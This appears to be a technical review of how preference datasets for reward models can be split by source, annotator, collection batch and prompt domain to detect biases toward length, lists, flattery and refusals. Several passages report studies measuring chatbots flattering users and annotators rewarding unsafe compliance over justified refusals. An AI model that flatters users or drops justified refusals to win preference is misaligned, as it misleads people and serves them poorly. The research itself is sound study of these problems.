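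Whether the source datasets differ on sycophancy also depends on how it is defined. Movva and colleagues describe a critical stance as the opposite of sycophancy, and by that measure the preferences in Reddit and Community Alignment run in opposite directions. But a response can criticise a plan's environmental effects without contradicting anything the user believes. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets and found more emotional validation and hedging in the preferred responses, but no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. It pooled the three datasets, so we can't tell from its figures whether splitting by source would help.

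### Refusals

On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, so the refusal wins about 35% of the time. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that voters had usually chosen an unsafe response over a justified refusal. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points, so the refusal wins about 57% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which was built for safety training, one version of this compliance feature lowers the win rate by 34 points, so the refusal wins 67% of the time.

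Suppose a developer combines HH-RLHF with LMArena, and 90% of the pairs where only one response refuses come from HH-RLHF. The refusal wins about 55% of these pairs overall, and pooled training gives it a bonus of 0.19. Splitting by source gives both datasets equal weight, which lowers the average win rate to 46% and turns the bonus into a deduction of 0.17 before any invariance penalty is applied. A heavy penalty then pushes the score for refusing to nearly zero, so the reward model has almost no preference between refusing a dangerous request and fulfilling it.

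This example treats refusal as one feature, although its value depends on the request. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal on its own hardly distinguished chosen from rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues' results suggest that this is because annotators prefer justified refusals but dislike needless ones, so the two effects can cancel out. HH-RLHF annotators also disliked responses that deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering, by 14 points. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could learn the distinction from HH-RLHF alone, but the LMArena votes contradict it on dangerous requests, so the penalty would remove it from the score.

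Refusals also have different causes. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones in nearly 50,000 LMArena comparisons. An audit should make the same distinction, since a developer may want to reward a model for declining to help with a crime but not for failing to open a file.

When two sources disagree about something the developer cares about, the developer has to decide which is right. Movva and colleagues did this for LMArena by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing gives 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, it chose the safe answer on 46.2%, and its accuracy on the rest of the test did not change significantly.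 They did not compare this with an invariance penalty, but a penalty could at best have made the model indifferent to refusal.

### Attributes that never vary within a pair

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for an attribute is measurable if the two responses in a pair sometimes differ in that attribute, and expressed if the difference predicts the label. If both responses are always equally formal, the labels contain no information about whether annotators prefer formality.

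PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the preferences a dataset can measure depend on how its responses were produced. Both projects asked annotators to start a conversation about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, some of which answered questions about abortion or religion while others declined, so it can measure a preference about refusing. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing different values. Its responses differ in whether they stress tradition, community or the environment, but none of the 31 features found in the dataset concerns refusal.

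In the penalty, an unmeasurable attribute looks the same as an invariant one. If a share m of the pairs in an environment differ in an attribute, and b is the model's only bonus, the derivative becomes

gₑ = m · b · (σ(b) − pₑ).

When m is zero, the derivative is zero for any bonus. In Community Alignment, only about 30% of pairs differ in agreeableness, so the derivative is about 30% as large as it would be if all pairs did, and its square is about 9% as large.

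Splitting by source could fail on data like that used in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They removed from UltraFeedback every response pair that contained lists, then added a small set of pairs in which the version with a list always won. The added pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, yet they raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A source split could miss this contamination because the cleaned data has no pairs that differ in lists to contrast with the added set. Within the added set, the derivative approaches zero both when the bonus for lists is zero and when it is very large, and the ordinary loss favours the large bonus. Making the added set its own environment would also raise its weight from 0.7% to half of the total. Before splitting by source, a developer should check that every source contains enough pairs that differ in the target attribute.

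### Prompts, responses and annotators change together

The datasets in the first table differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so a reversal between two of them could come from any of the three. The penalty is safest to apply when the reversal comes from the responses.

The reversal over jokes may arise because Reddit users enjoy jokes more than Anthropic's crowdworkers do. But the Reddit jokes may also have been funnier, since people wrote the Reddit comments and a language model wrote the HH-RLHF responses, and the Reddit questions may have suited humour better. Movva and colleagues' regression controls for length but not for quality, and they note that their features correlate with the annotators' choices but may not cause them.

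Responses that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points on Community Alignment, and the examples suggest that annotators rejected them as irrelevant. Someone asks for help with a formal outfit or a first website, and one response turns to sustainability because the model was instructed to produce diverse values. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers about climate policy. Adding a second source would help only if its pairs also differed in how much they discussed sustainability.

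The labelling procedure can matter as much as who does the labelling. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback than in the other datasets they examined. They suggest this is because GPT-4 scored each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following before the scores were averaged into a preference. On LMArena, the person who judges the responses also chose the prompt, so most of the evidence about refusing dangerous requests comes from the people who made them. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, therefore model the decision to make a risky request together with the choice between responses.

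A developer can separate some of these causes by having one panel relabel a sample of pairs from both sources. If the agreement rate for jokes still differs between the sources, the difference comes from the prompts or the responses. If the difference disappears, it came from the original annotators or their instructions, which may also have affected judgements of quality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, used a similar design to compare ways of generating responses. It had a single GPT-4o judge label every dataset in the comparison, including the original PRISM responses, so the standard of judgement stayed the same.

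If all the training pairs were relabelled in this way, only the prompts and responses would differ between sources. A language model would make this affordable, but its biases would affect the labels in every environment. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, and it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. If the same model labels every source, such a bias could be equally strong in all of them, and the penalty would not remove it.

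## Dataset audits: splitting by annotator and collection batch

When one judge relabels every source, the labelling stays the same while the prompts and responses change. If several people judge the same pairs, splitting by annotator instead creates environments that differ only in who did the judging. Splitting by collection batch often changes the prompts or responses as well as the annotators. An audit of either split should check whether labels from some annotators or batches favor length or flattery more than others.

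### A shared taste for length

MultiPref is one of the few public preference datasets that record who made each judgement. It contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts from a pool of 227 people. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) counted a response as longer if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and 59% of the judgements involved such a pair. With ties excluded, annotators favoured the longer response 73% of the time, or by 0.99 in log-odds. The log-odds for Markdown formatting were almost the same, at 0.98. The rates of 55% to 64% in the earlier table of source datasets are lower partly because they include pairs of nearly equal length.

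The average does not show how much annotators differ, and individual estimates are imprecise. The average MultiPref annotator made about 136 judgements, of which about 80 had a clear length difference. With 80 judgements and an agreement rate of 73%, the 95% interval for one person's log-odds is about ± 0.5. Treating each annotator as an environment would therefore produce a lot of apparent disagreement by chance.

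Ferrara and colleagues model the judgements by giving each annotator k a personal bias θₖ towards the attribute:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + θₖ · d )

Here r is the reward that all annotators share, and d is 1 if only A has the attribute, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every θₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They prove that the judgements determine the differences between the annotators' biases, provided shared comparisons link the annotators, but not the average bias. If everyone likes long answers equally, we cannot tell from the data whether length is a bias or part of what makes an answer good.

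A heavy invariance penalty can remove a feature's whole bonus because of a small difference between groups. Suppose length is the model's only feature and two equally large groups of annotators favour it by 0.9 and 1.1 in log-odds, which corresponds to agreement rates of 71% and 75%. The best bonus for length is still about 0.99 with λ = 100, but it is close to zero with λ = 1,000, so the penalty removes even the 0.9 that both groups share. If both groups favoured length equally, the penalty would not reduce the bonus at all.

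Training results on MultiPref suggest that annotators' shared taste matters more than their differences. When Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned two language models with direct preference optimisation, the average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens in the smaller model and from 310 to 378 in the larger one. GroupDRO, with each annotator as a group, did not help, giving averages of 390 and 381 tokens. Their own method, which estimates the bias during training and keeps it out of the language model, removed about half of the increase. It worked about as well with one bias parameter for all annotators as with a separate adjustment for each.

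GroupDRO is not an invariance penalty, so its results are indirect evidence about IRM. Ferrara and colleagues also tested it on 60 simulated annotators in three classes, with answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. All three classes favoured women's names. Two favoured names associated with Black people, while the third had the opposite preference. With the classes as groups, GroupDRO removed only 4% to 8% of the shift towards women's names. It removed more of the racial shift, on which the classes disagreed, but still only 11% to 18%.

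The 73% figure combines crowd workers and experts, so it cannot show whether they differ. Each pool made roughly 9,000 judgements involving a clear difference in length, which is probably enough to detect a gap of about 1.5 percentage points between their agreement rates. But developers recruit experts because experts notice errors that other people miss, so the link between quality and preference may also differ between the pools.

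### Lists divide annotators more than anything else

Community Alignment has enough judgements per person to compare individual tastes. Movva and colleagues extended the regression behind their dataset comparisons by letting each feature's effect vary by annotator. Each person's slope is the change in log-odds when a feature increases by one standard deviation, with length held constant. The table shows the five features whose slopes varied most, and its last column gives the share of annotators whose preference is opposite to the average. The 18% is their estimate, and the other shares follow from their assumption that slopes are normally distributed.

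| Feature of the response | Average slope | Standard deviation | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text in plain prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

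A split by annotator is therefore most promising for lists. Dividing annotators at random would average out their individual differences. With 300 people in each group, the average slopes for paragraphs would typically differ by only about 0.03. Dividing annotators at the median slope would give averages of about −0.70 and −0.04, so one group would strongly prefer lists and the other would hardly care.

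Grouping annotators by taste requires estimating each person's taste from their own choices. If the developer then uses the same choices as training pairs, people who picked several lists by chance end up in the list-loving group and exaggerate the difference between groups. The developer can avoid this by using some of each annotator's conversations to form the groups and the rest to train the reward model.

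Making each annotator an environment would penalise other preferences as well. The slope for direct, practical suggestions averages 0.39 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so about two-thirds of annotators fall between 0.17 and 0.61. A heavy penalty would remove directness from the score, as it would in a split by source. Grouping annotators by their taste for lists avoids this only if that taste is unrelated to their taste for directness.

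Splitting annotators by demographic group doesn't depend on their individual choices. Movva and colleagues tested whether preferences in Community Alignment varied with age, gender, education, country and politics. The preference for paragraphs over lists varied significantly with age, gender and education. It was the only preference that varied significantly with age, so of these splits, age best isolates it. The preference for direct, practical suggestions also varied with education, so a split by education would probably penalise directness too. A significant difference isn't necessarily large, and a preference without one may still vary between groups.

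None of this applies directly to length, which Movva and colleagues included only as a control. Annotators could vary widely in their preference for lists but hardly vary in their preference for longer responses.

### A recruitment wave that reward models memorised

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova's *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a collection batch can leave a trace in a reward model. For both PRISM and an English-language part of Community Alignment, they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They held out whole annotators at a time, so a model not trained on a pair was not trained on any of that annotator's other choices either.

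They measure memorisation as the average probability that the models assign to the annotator's choice when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it was not. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.40 give a memorisation score of 0.55.

They then trained a small neural network to predict this number from properties of the pair and the annotator. They used Shapley values to divide each prediction among those properties. A Shapley value is a property's average contribution to the prediction across different combinations of the other properties. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

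In PRISM, the most important property was the language model that wrote each response, with an average contribution of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the strength of the annotator's preference and 0.06 for everything known about the annotator. The reward models learned to favour the style of some of PRISM's 21 language models over others.

This shortcut was unavailable in Community Alignment, which used a single language model. Preference strength mattered most there (0.47), followed by annotator characteristics (0.19). The effect of annotator characteristics came mainly from people with at most a completed secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much less well when those choices were left out of training.

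Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics that would explain this. The main difference was that almost all of these annotators were recruited in a second wave, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education. The reward models never received information about education or recruitment, so they must have learned the difference from the conversations and choices.

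A split by wave would therefore separate pairs that differ in some way that matters to a reward model. But it could be any of several things:

- The second wave may have had different tastes, which could include length or flattery.
- Its annotators may have chosen less consistently. Reward models would predict such choices poorly on new pairs but could still memorise them.
- Its prompts may have differed in some way other than topic, since annotators usually wrote their own.

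The effects of wave also cannot be separated from those of education. The second wave made up about 13% of the annotators, and nearly everyone in it was in the least educated group. Only about 2% of the annotators, roughly 15 people, were in that group but came from the first wave. The differences by education that Movva and colleagues found in this dataset may therefore partly be differences between waves.

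Agreement rates can help distinguish a change of taste from careless choices. If some of the second wave's choices are random, every attribute's margin over 50% shrinks by the same proportion. In the earlier example, careless annotation lowered the rate for quality from 75% to 65%, and it would lower a 60% rate for length to 56%. If the rate for length changes while quality stays at 75%, the second wave has a different taste for length, and the split is usable. If both margins shrink by the same proportion, the split is not usable, because carelessness would explain the change.

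The study reports the influence of length and complexity for each dataset as a whole and does not compare the waves. Length and complexity influenced predictions about twice as much for unseen pairs as for training pairs. The models relied on length for new pairs and memorised the training pairs where the shorter or simpler response had won. Sycophancy had little influence overall, but the models predicted unseen choices less well when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question.

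Memorisation also weakens the invariance penalty. Suppose the shorter response won, but the reward model scores it one point below the longer one. The pair then contributes +0.73 to the sum behind the derivative gₑ. Once the model has memorised the pair and scores the shorter response five points higher, the contribution is −0.03. If the model memorises such exceptions in every environment, the penalty on the training pairs nearly disappears, although the model still relies on length for new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data to study memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after the first pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, so stopping there would reduce the problem without lowering held-out accuracy.

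These results describe associations. Each pair had only five models that had not seen it, so the estimates are noisy. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a reward model three times as large gave similar results.

### What changed between batches

A batch label is useful only with a record of how the batches were collected. The table compares the recorded divisions in three datasets.

| Dataset | Division | What changed | What stayed the same |
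|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowd workers and experts | The annotators | The prompts and responses |
| Community Alignment | First and second recruitment wave | The annotators, mainly in education, and the prompts they wrote | The language model that wrote the responses |
| PRISM | First turn of a conversation and later turns | The number of language models behind the responses, and the stage of the conversation | The annotator |

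MultiPref has the cleanest split because both annotator pools judged the same pairs. Community Alignment allows a similar comparison on a small scale. About 2% of its conversations (roughly 350 in the part Verhoeven and colleagues used) began with a ready-made prompt, and some of these prompts went to several people. Comparing the waves on shared prompts would show whether a difference in agreement rates comes from the annotators or from what they asked.

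In PRISM, by contrast, the same annotator judges both batches, the first turn of a conversation and the later turns. In the first turn, the annotator compares responses from up to four language models, and the highest-rated model then writes all the later responses. But two responses from one model probably differ less in features such as refusals than responses from different models do, and the later responses come only from a model that the annotator already liked.

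Audits of preference datasets such as HH-RLHF need to keep batch labels. Movva and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF as a single dataset, so one cannot tell from their averages whether preferences changed during its collection, or whether new annotators or a new chatbot caused any change.

### People and language models as two batches

A developer can create a new batch by using a language model to relabel pairs that people have already judged. The prompts and responses stay the same, and the only cost is running the model. The split exposes a bias toward an attribute if the human and model labels differ in how strongly they favour it.

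Human and language model annotators may differ little in their preference for length and lists. The longer response won equally often in HelpSteer3, which people labeled, and in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Lists did about as well with Community Alignment annotators as with GPT-4 Turbo. These results come from different response pairs, so they are only a rough guide. Jargon and vagueness look more likely to show a difference, because a language model annotator might disagree with people about them as often as Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models did.

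*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a reason to test a correction on both human and language-model labels. The paper treats the two kinds of judgement as separate distributions on which to measure a reward model's reliance on a cue. Corrections based on the two sets of labels can differ, and chatbots trained with the corrected reward models can then behave differently. One correction might remove a bias while the other shifts it to a related cue or lowers the quality of the answers.

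Flattery can be related to response length. One paper examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

Suppose human annotators prefer long answers and a language-model annotator's labels don't depend on length. In pairs like these, where the flattering response is shorter, it would lose more often under the human labels. The agreement rate for flattery would then differ between the two batches even if flattery affected neither set of labels. The regression on named attributes described earlier can separate the effects of length and flattery if it includes both.

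The result also depends on how flattery is measured. The 124.5-character figure comes from having a language model assess the full responses. When the researchers asked the eight models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, siding with the user had no reliable association with length. An audit is particularly vulnerable to this problem if it uses the same language model to measure flattery and to supply the second batch of labels, because the model's mistakes about what counts as flattery could affect both.

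### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Holding the prompts and responses fixed removes many competing explanations, but the penalty then acts on differences in the annotators' judgement. This is a poor choice for attributes where people legitimately want different things.

For example, one Community Alignment annotator preferred a list because it made a cycling route easier to read and understand. Such preferences are stable enough to help predict a person's other choices. Movva and colleagues learned each person's taste for lists from up to 16 conversations, which improved their predictions by as much as 1.1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. A heavy penalty would make the reward model indifferent between lists and paragraphs, so the 82% who prefer lists and the 18% who prefer paragraphs would get their preferred format only by chance. Giving each person's taste its own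 weight, as Movva and colleagues did, would serve both groups better.

Annotators can also disagree about quality itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists used the same written criteria to rate identical chatbot responses on mental health. Their agreement was low, with a coefficient between 0.09 and 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement). Interviews traced consistent differences in their ratings to incompatible clinical approaches rather than carelessness. If each psychiatrist were treated as an environment, the penalty could remove the clinical judgements they disagree on and leave a preference for length or a reassuring tone, as long as all three shared it.

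## Dataset audits: splitting by prompt domain

A split by prompt domain might put coding questions in one environment and requests for advice in another. The prompts then differ between environments, but both responses in a pair share a prompt, so features of the prompt alone cancel out when the responses are compared. The split is useful only if the domains also differ in how strongly length, formatting or flattery predicts the label. The effect of length can vary even for one person, who may want a long answer to one question and a short answer to the next.

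### Assigning prompts to domains

Some datasets come with domain labels. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies 137,293 votes from a French government website where people compare chatbots. Each conversation in the data has one of about 18 subject labels, assigned with the help of a language model.

Without such labels, a developer can cluster the prompts or have a language model tag them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did both with prompts from a website where visitors vote between two chatbots that can search the web. It converted 11,764 English prompts to embeddings and grouped nearby ones. The largest clusters were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%). For the tagging, GPT-4.1 assigned each prompt one of nine intents, for about $20 in total. Its tags agreed well with human ones, with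 a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement) when each prompt could have two intents.

Clustering mostly groups prompts by subject, while intent labels group them by the kind of answer the user wants. A question about who invented lambda calculus and one about the date of the Mona Lisa are both factual lookups, but clustering would more likely group the lambda calculus question with a request to explain gradient descent. Intent is probably more closely related to answer length than subject is. Answers averaged 168 words for factual lookups and 423 for creative writing.

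A third method is to look for the prompts that change what people reward. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 votes from Arena (formerly LMArena). They looked for the three directions in the prompt embeddings that best predict how winning responses differ from losing ones in features such as length. Each prompt gets a score on each direction, and a developer could split the data at the median score. As when grouping annotators by taste, the developer should find the directions on one part of the data and apply them to another.

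### Measured differences between domains

The evidence is clearest for length. Miroyan and colleagues added the difference in length to a Bradley-Terry regression and found a coefficient of 0.334 over all prompts but only 0.156 on factual lookups. If one unit is a standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 58% of the time overall and 54% on factual lookups. Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy fixed, as judged by a language model, and found that the longer response's win rate rose from 60% to 66% when one of their prompt scores rose by one standard deviation.

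Controversial topics also change the effect of length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that a response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher on average, and that this effect was 1.68 points larger on controversial topics. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points on average, but 1.43 points less on controversial topics. The effect of relevance changed more in proportion to its average than the effect of length did, so an invariance penalty across this split could weaken the learned reward for relevance more than the one for length. Wording typical of refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points on average, but by 1.18 points less on controversial topics.

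The evidence on formatting is weaker. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style controls to Arena's rankings, gives coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. It reports separate rankings for hard prompts, but not separate coefficients. With the controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th overall and from 4th to 11th on hard prompts. A change in rank also depends on how close the other chatbots' scores are, so the larger drop on hard prompts does not show that style matters more there.

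Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones. Splitting by conversation length might therefore work better for bold text than splitting by subject, although users choose whether to continue a conversation. Fradkin and colleagues found that preferences for tables vary far less between prompts than between users, which favours splitting by annotator.

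Most of the evidence on flattery concerns how often it occurs. *PRISM-X* (2026) rated chatbot responses for sycophancy and found scores 0.71 points higher in conversations about values, and 0.52 higher in controversial ones, than a baseline of 2.17. These scores don't show whether flattering responses are chosen more often in those domains. The closest evidence on choices is the earlier breakdown of LMArena votes by stakes, in which the margin for the more agreeable response was about twice as large in high-stakes conversations as in low-stakes ones.

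### Why people choose, topic by topic

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) compared the reasons behind people's choices across topics. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 single-turn English comparisons from Chatbot Arena, including which response had won, and asked for the likely reasons and the topic. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons and 3,012 topics. GPT-4o merged similar reasons and similar topics, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. That left 21 topics, and 21 categories of reason that covered more than 89% of the original reasons.

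In a test of the categories, 50 people each saw 20 comparisons and were asked why most people preferred the winner. The options included GPT-4o's reason for that comparison, other reasons from the same category, and unrelated reasons from the same topic and from the whole dataset. Participants chose GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. They also chose reasons from the right category more often than unrelated reasons from either the same topic or the whole dataset. The same list of preferences therefore seems to apply to every topic.

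How often each preference appears depends on the topic. Conciseness was most common as a reason in general knowledge and sports, and thoroughness in politics and in agriculture and food. Humour was almost absent from computer science but more common than average in the arts. These shares count only winning responses, so they are not agreement rates. Conciseness explained 15% of choices overall, but we can't tell from this how often a more concise response lost. A topic could also have more wins for conciseness simply because its responses differ more in length.

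The 21 topics could serve as environments, but the 21 categories of reason would be a poor choice. GPT-4o had access to the winner when it named the reason, so splitting by reason would make the environments depend on the label, as splitting by a model's errors does.

### When a whole dataset counts as a domain

"Domain" can also mean an entire dataset. Le and colleagues used it this way to test whether reward models work on kinds of preference data they were not trained on. They grouped three datasets under helpfulness and three under harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small model on half of the human or GPT-4 labels, had it relabel the other half, and trained a larger model on the new labels. They tested the larger model on the other two datasets in the group.

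Most of the accuracy loss came from changing datasets, not from the small model's labels. Averaged over all transfers, a large model trained on one dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points lower on another dataset than a model trained on that other dataset. Using the small model's labels lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points. ANCHOR, a method that keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before training, reduced this further loss to 0.2 points but could not remove the loss from changing datasets.

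The average effect of length reveals little about such differences, as the helpfulness results show. The longer response wins almost as often in HelpSteer3 as in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Yet a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 61.0% accuracy on the Anthropic data, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the Anthropic data itself. The datasets must differ in something else that affects a reward model, and using them as environments would mostly penalise that difference.

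### Two splits of the same votes

*Search Arena* can illustrate both a good and a useless split for length. The first split separates factual lookups, 19.3% of prompts, from all other prompts. If the overall length coefficient of 0.334 is roughly the weighted average of the two groups' coefficients, the coefficient for the other prompts is about 0.38.

The second split is a hypothetical division of the subject clusters into two equal halves, with lookups making up 15% of one and 24% of the other. If only the kind of task affects the preference for length, the two coefficients follow from these shares. The table shows the results of the coefficient test described earlier for both splits. The 95% intervals are calculated as if all 12,652 votes were decisive, so the real intervals would be wider.

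| Split | Environment | Votes | Length coefficient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By task | Factual lookups | 2,440 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | |
| By task | Everything else | 10,210 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| By subject | 15% lookups | 6,330 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | |
| By subject | 24% lookups | 6,330 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.07 |

The length effect varies across groups when the data is split by task, but barely varies when it is split by subject. For a model whose only feature is length, a penalty with λ = 1,000 cuts the best length score from 0.27 to less than 0.01 under the task split, but leaves it at 0.33 under the subject split.

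How developers measure length matters more when splitting by domain than in other splits, because typical answer lengths vary widely between tasks. Twenty extra words double a 20-word answer but lengthen a 500-word one by only 4%. LMSYS therefore divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two responses. With raw word counts, the length coefficient could differ between domains even if people cared equally about proportional differences.

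Splitting by task passes only half of the test. Fradkin and colleagues found that how much people value accuracy also depends on the prompt, so the link between quality and the label probably changes between tasks too.

### Tutorials and lookups

Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the time when users ask for a tutorial and 50% of the time when they look up a fact. There are two plausible explanations:

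- Longer tutorials include steps that users need, while a date or a name needs no elaboration.
- Users can't easily check a tutorial, so they take length as a sign of quality. They can see at once whether a lookup answers the question.

The first explanation describes a correct response to context and the second describes a bias, but both produce the same agreement rates. If the reward model applies a single length bonus to all prompts, the best bonus is 0.41 without a penalty and about 0.03 with λ = 100. This reduction is an improvement if the second explanation is right, but if the first is right, the model almost stops rewarding the extra steps that tutorial users wanted.

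A reward model that reads the prompt can instead give length a bonus of 0.85 in tutorials and none in lookups, which matches the agreement rate in each environment. Both derivatives are then zero, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero for any λ, and this solution also has the lowest ordinary loss. The penalty therefore flattens the length effect only if the model cannot tell the domains apart or has not learned to treat them differently. A large language model can usually recognise a request for a tutorial, so a split by domain may leave the length effect in place whether it is a useful preference (the first explanation) or a bias (the second).

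Other penalties can still weaken the effect. V-REx penalises differences in average loss between domains. The lowest possible loss in this example is 0.61 for tutorials and 0.69 for lookups, so V-REx would penalise the tutorial bonus even though the bonus fits the data perfectly.

### Separating wanted detail from length bias

Rewritten answers can help distinguish the two explanations. For a sample of prompts in each domain, a developer would prepare a short answer, a detailed answer with useful additions, and a padded answer that is as long as the detailed one but adds nothing to the short one. People would then make two comparisons.

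| Comparison | What differs | If the result varies by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Padded against short | Length, with the same information | Length biases people more in one domain |
| Detailed against padded | Information, at the same length | People want detail more in one domain |

If tutorial users prefer the padded answer to the short one and lookup users do not, the difference between domains is at least partly bias. With 400 judgements of each comparison per domain, the 95% interval for the difference between two win rates is about ±7 percentage points.

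Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ran related tests with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than not, while asking for a more detailed answer raised the win rate. This suggests that GPT-4 responds more to information than to length itself, but it doesn't show whether people do the same. In one of their examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the longer answer and human judges chose the shorter one.

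Writing answers that differ only in length is difficult. In *JudgmentBench*'s (2026) original comparisons, the response designed to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time, so its 66.9% win rate could reflect either quality or length. The researchers then generated new versions in which the worse response was longer and asked the same annotators to judge again. They caution that this still does not isolate length, because a longer version may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change quality in other ways. A second panel could check that the padded and short answers contain the same information before anyone compares them.

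## Training studies that used a split on preference or reward data

No published study seems to have trained reward models on the same preference pairs under several of the four splits. The closest evidence comes from studies that each tried one kind of group. Most of them hold constant something other than the label relation, such as the average reward or the distribution of scores, so they test IRM only indirectly.

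### Inferred groups during reinforcement learning

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) inferred groups at the stage after reward modelling, when a chatbot trains against a fixed reward model. Their method builds on EIIL, by Creager and colleagues, but keeps updating the groups instead of inferring them once from a frozen model.

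Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a critic, a second network that predicts the return, meaning the total reward a response will earn. Zheng and colleagues added a small classifier to the critic's last layer. For each response the chatbot generates, the classifier gives the probability that it belongs to each of two groups. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the classifier to make the variance of the two groups' average returns as large as possible.
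2. Adjust the chatbot to maximise its average return minus β times that variance.

They also changed the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the chatbot drifts from its starting model. In their version, the penalty grows with the probability that a response belongs to the higher-return group, so the chatbot is freer to change on prompts where it is doing badly.

They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of a model trained in the standard way, with a fixed KL penalty. The table gives its win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

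| Version | HH-RLHF, harmful prompts | HH-RLHF, helpful prompts | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |

Human judges gave the full method similar margins of 12.9, 17.7 and 16.9 points. The penalty on differences between groups therefore seems to improve the chatbot, but the experiment doesn't show that the penalty removes a bias. Zheng and colleagues did not report how long or flattering the responses were, and told GPT-4 to ignore length.

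The groups probably reflect differences between prompts much more than differences in length. The chatbot's reward rose quickly and fluctuated on one group, and rose slowly and steadily on the other. Zheng and colleagues call these the simple and the difficult group. The classifier's objective should produce such a split, because the easiest way to separate high returns from low ones is to separate prompts on which the chatbot scores well from prompts on which it scores badly. For example, if differences between prompts contribute a standard deviation of 1 to the return and differences in length contribute 0.3, a classifier that splits the responses at the median return produces groups that differ by about 1.5 standard deviations in the prompt component and by less than 0.5 in length.

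Some of the difference between prompts may not reflect difficulty. The pairwise loss leaves each prompt's overall score level arbitrary, and a classifier that detects differences in return can pick up these offsets.

The variance penalty also would not penalize the most familiar form of length bias. If the chatbot learned to pad every answer and gained two points each time, both groups' average returns would rise by two and the variance would stay the same.

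Zheng and colleagues varied one aspect of the split, the number of groups. Going from two groups to ten raised the margin on harmful prompts from 14.5 to 31.4 points but lowered it on summaries from 16.4 to 7.3.

### Groups defined by the attribute itself

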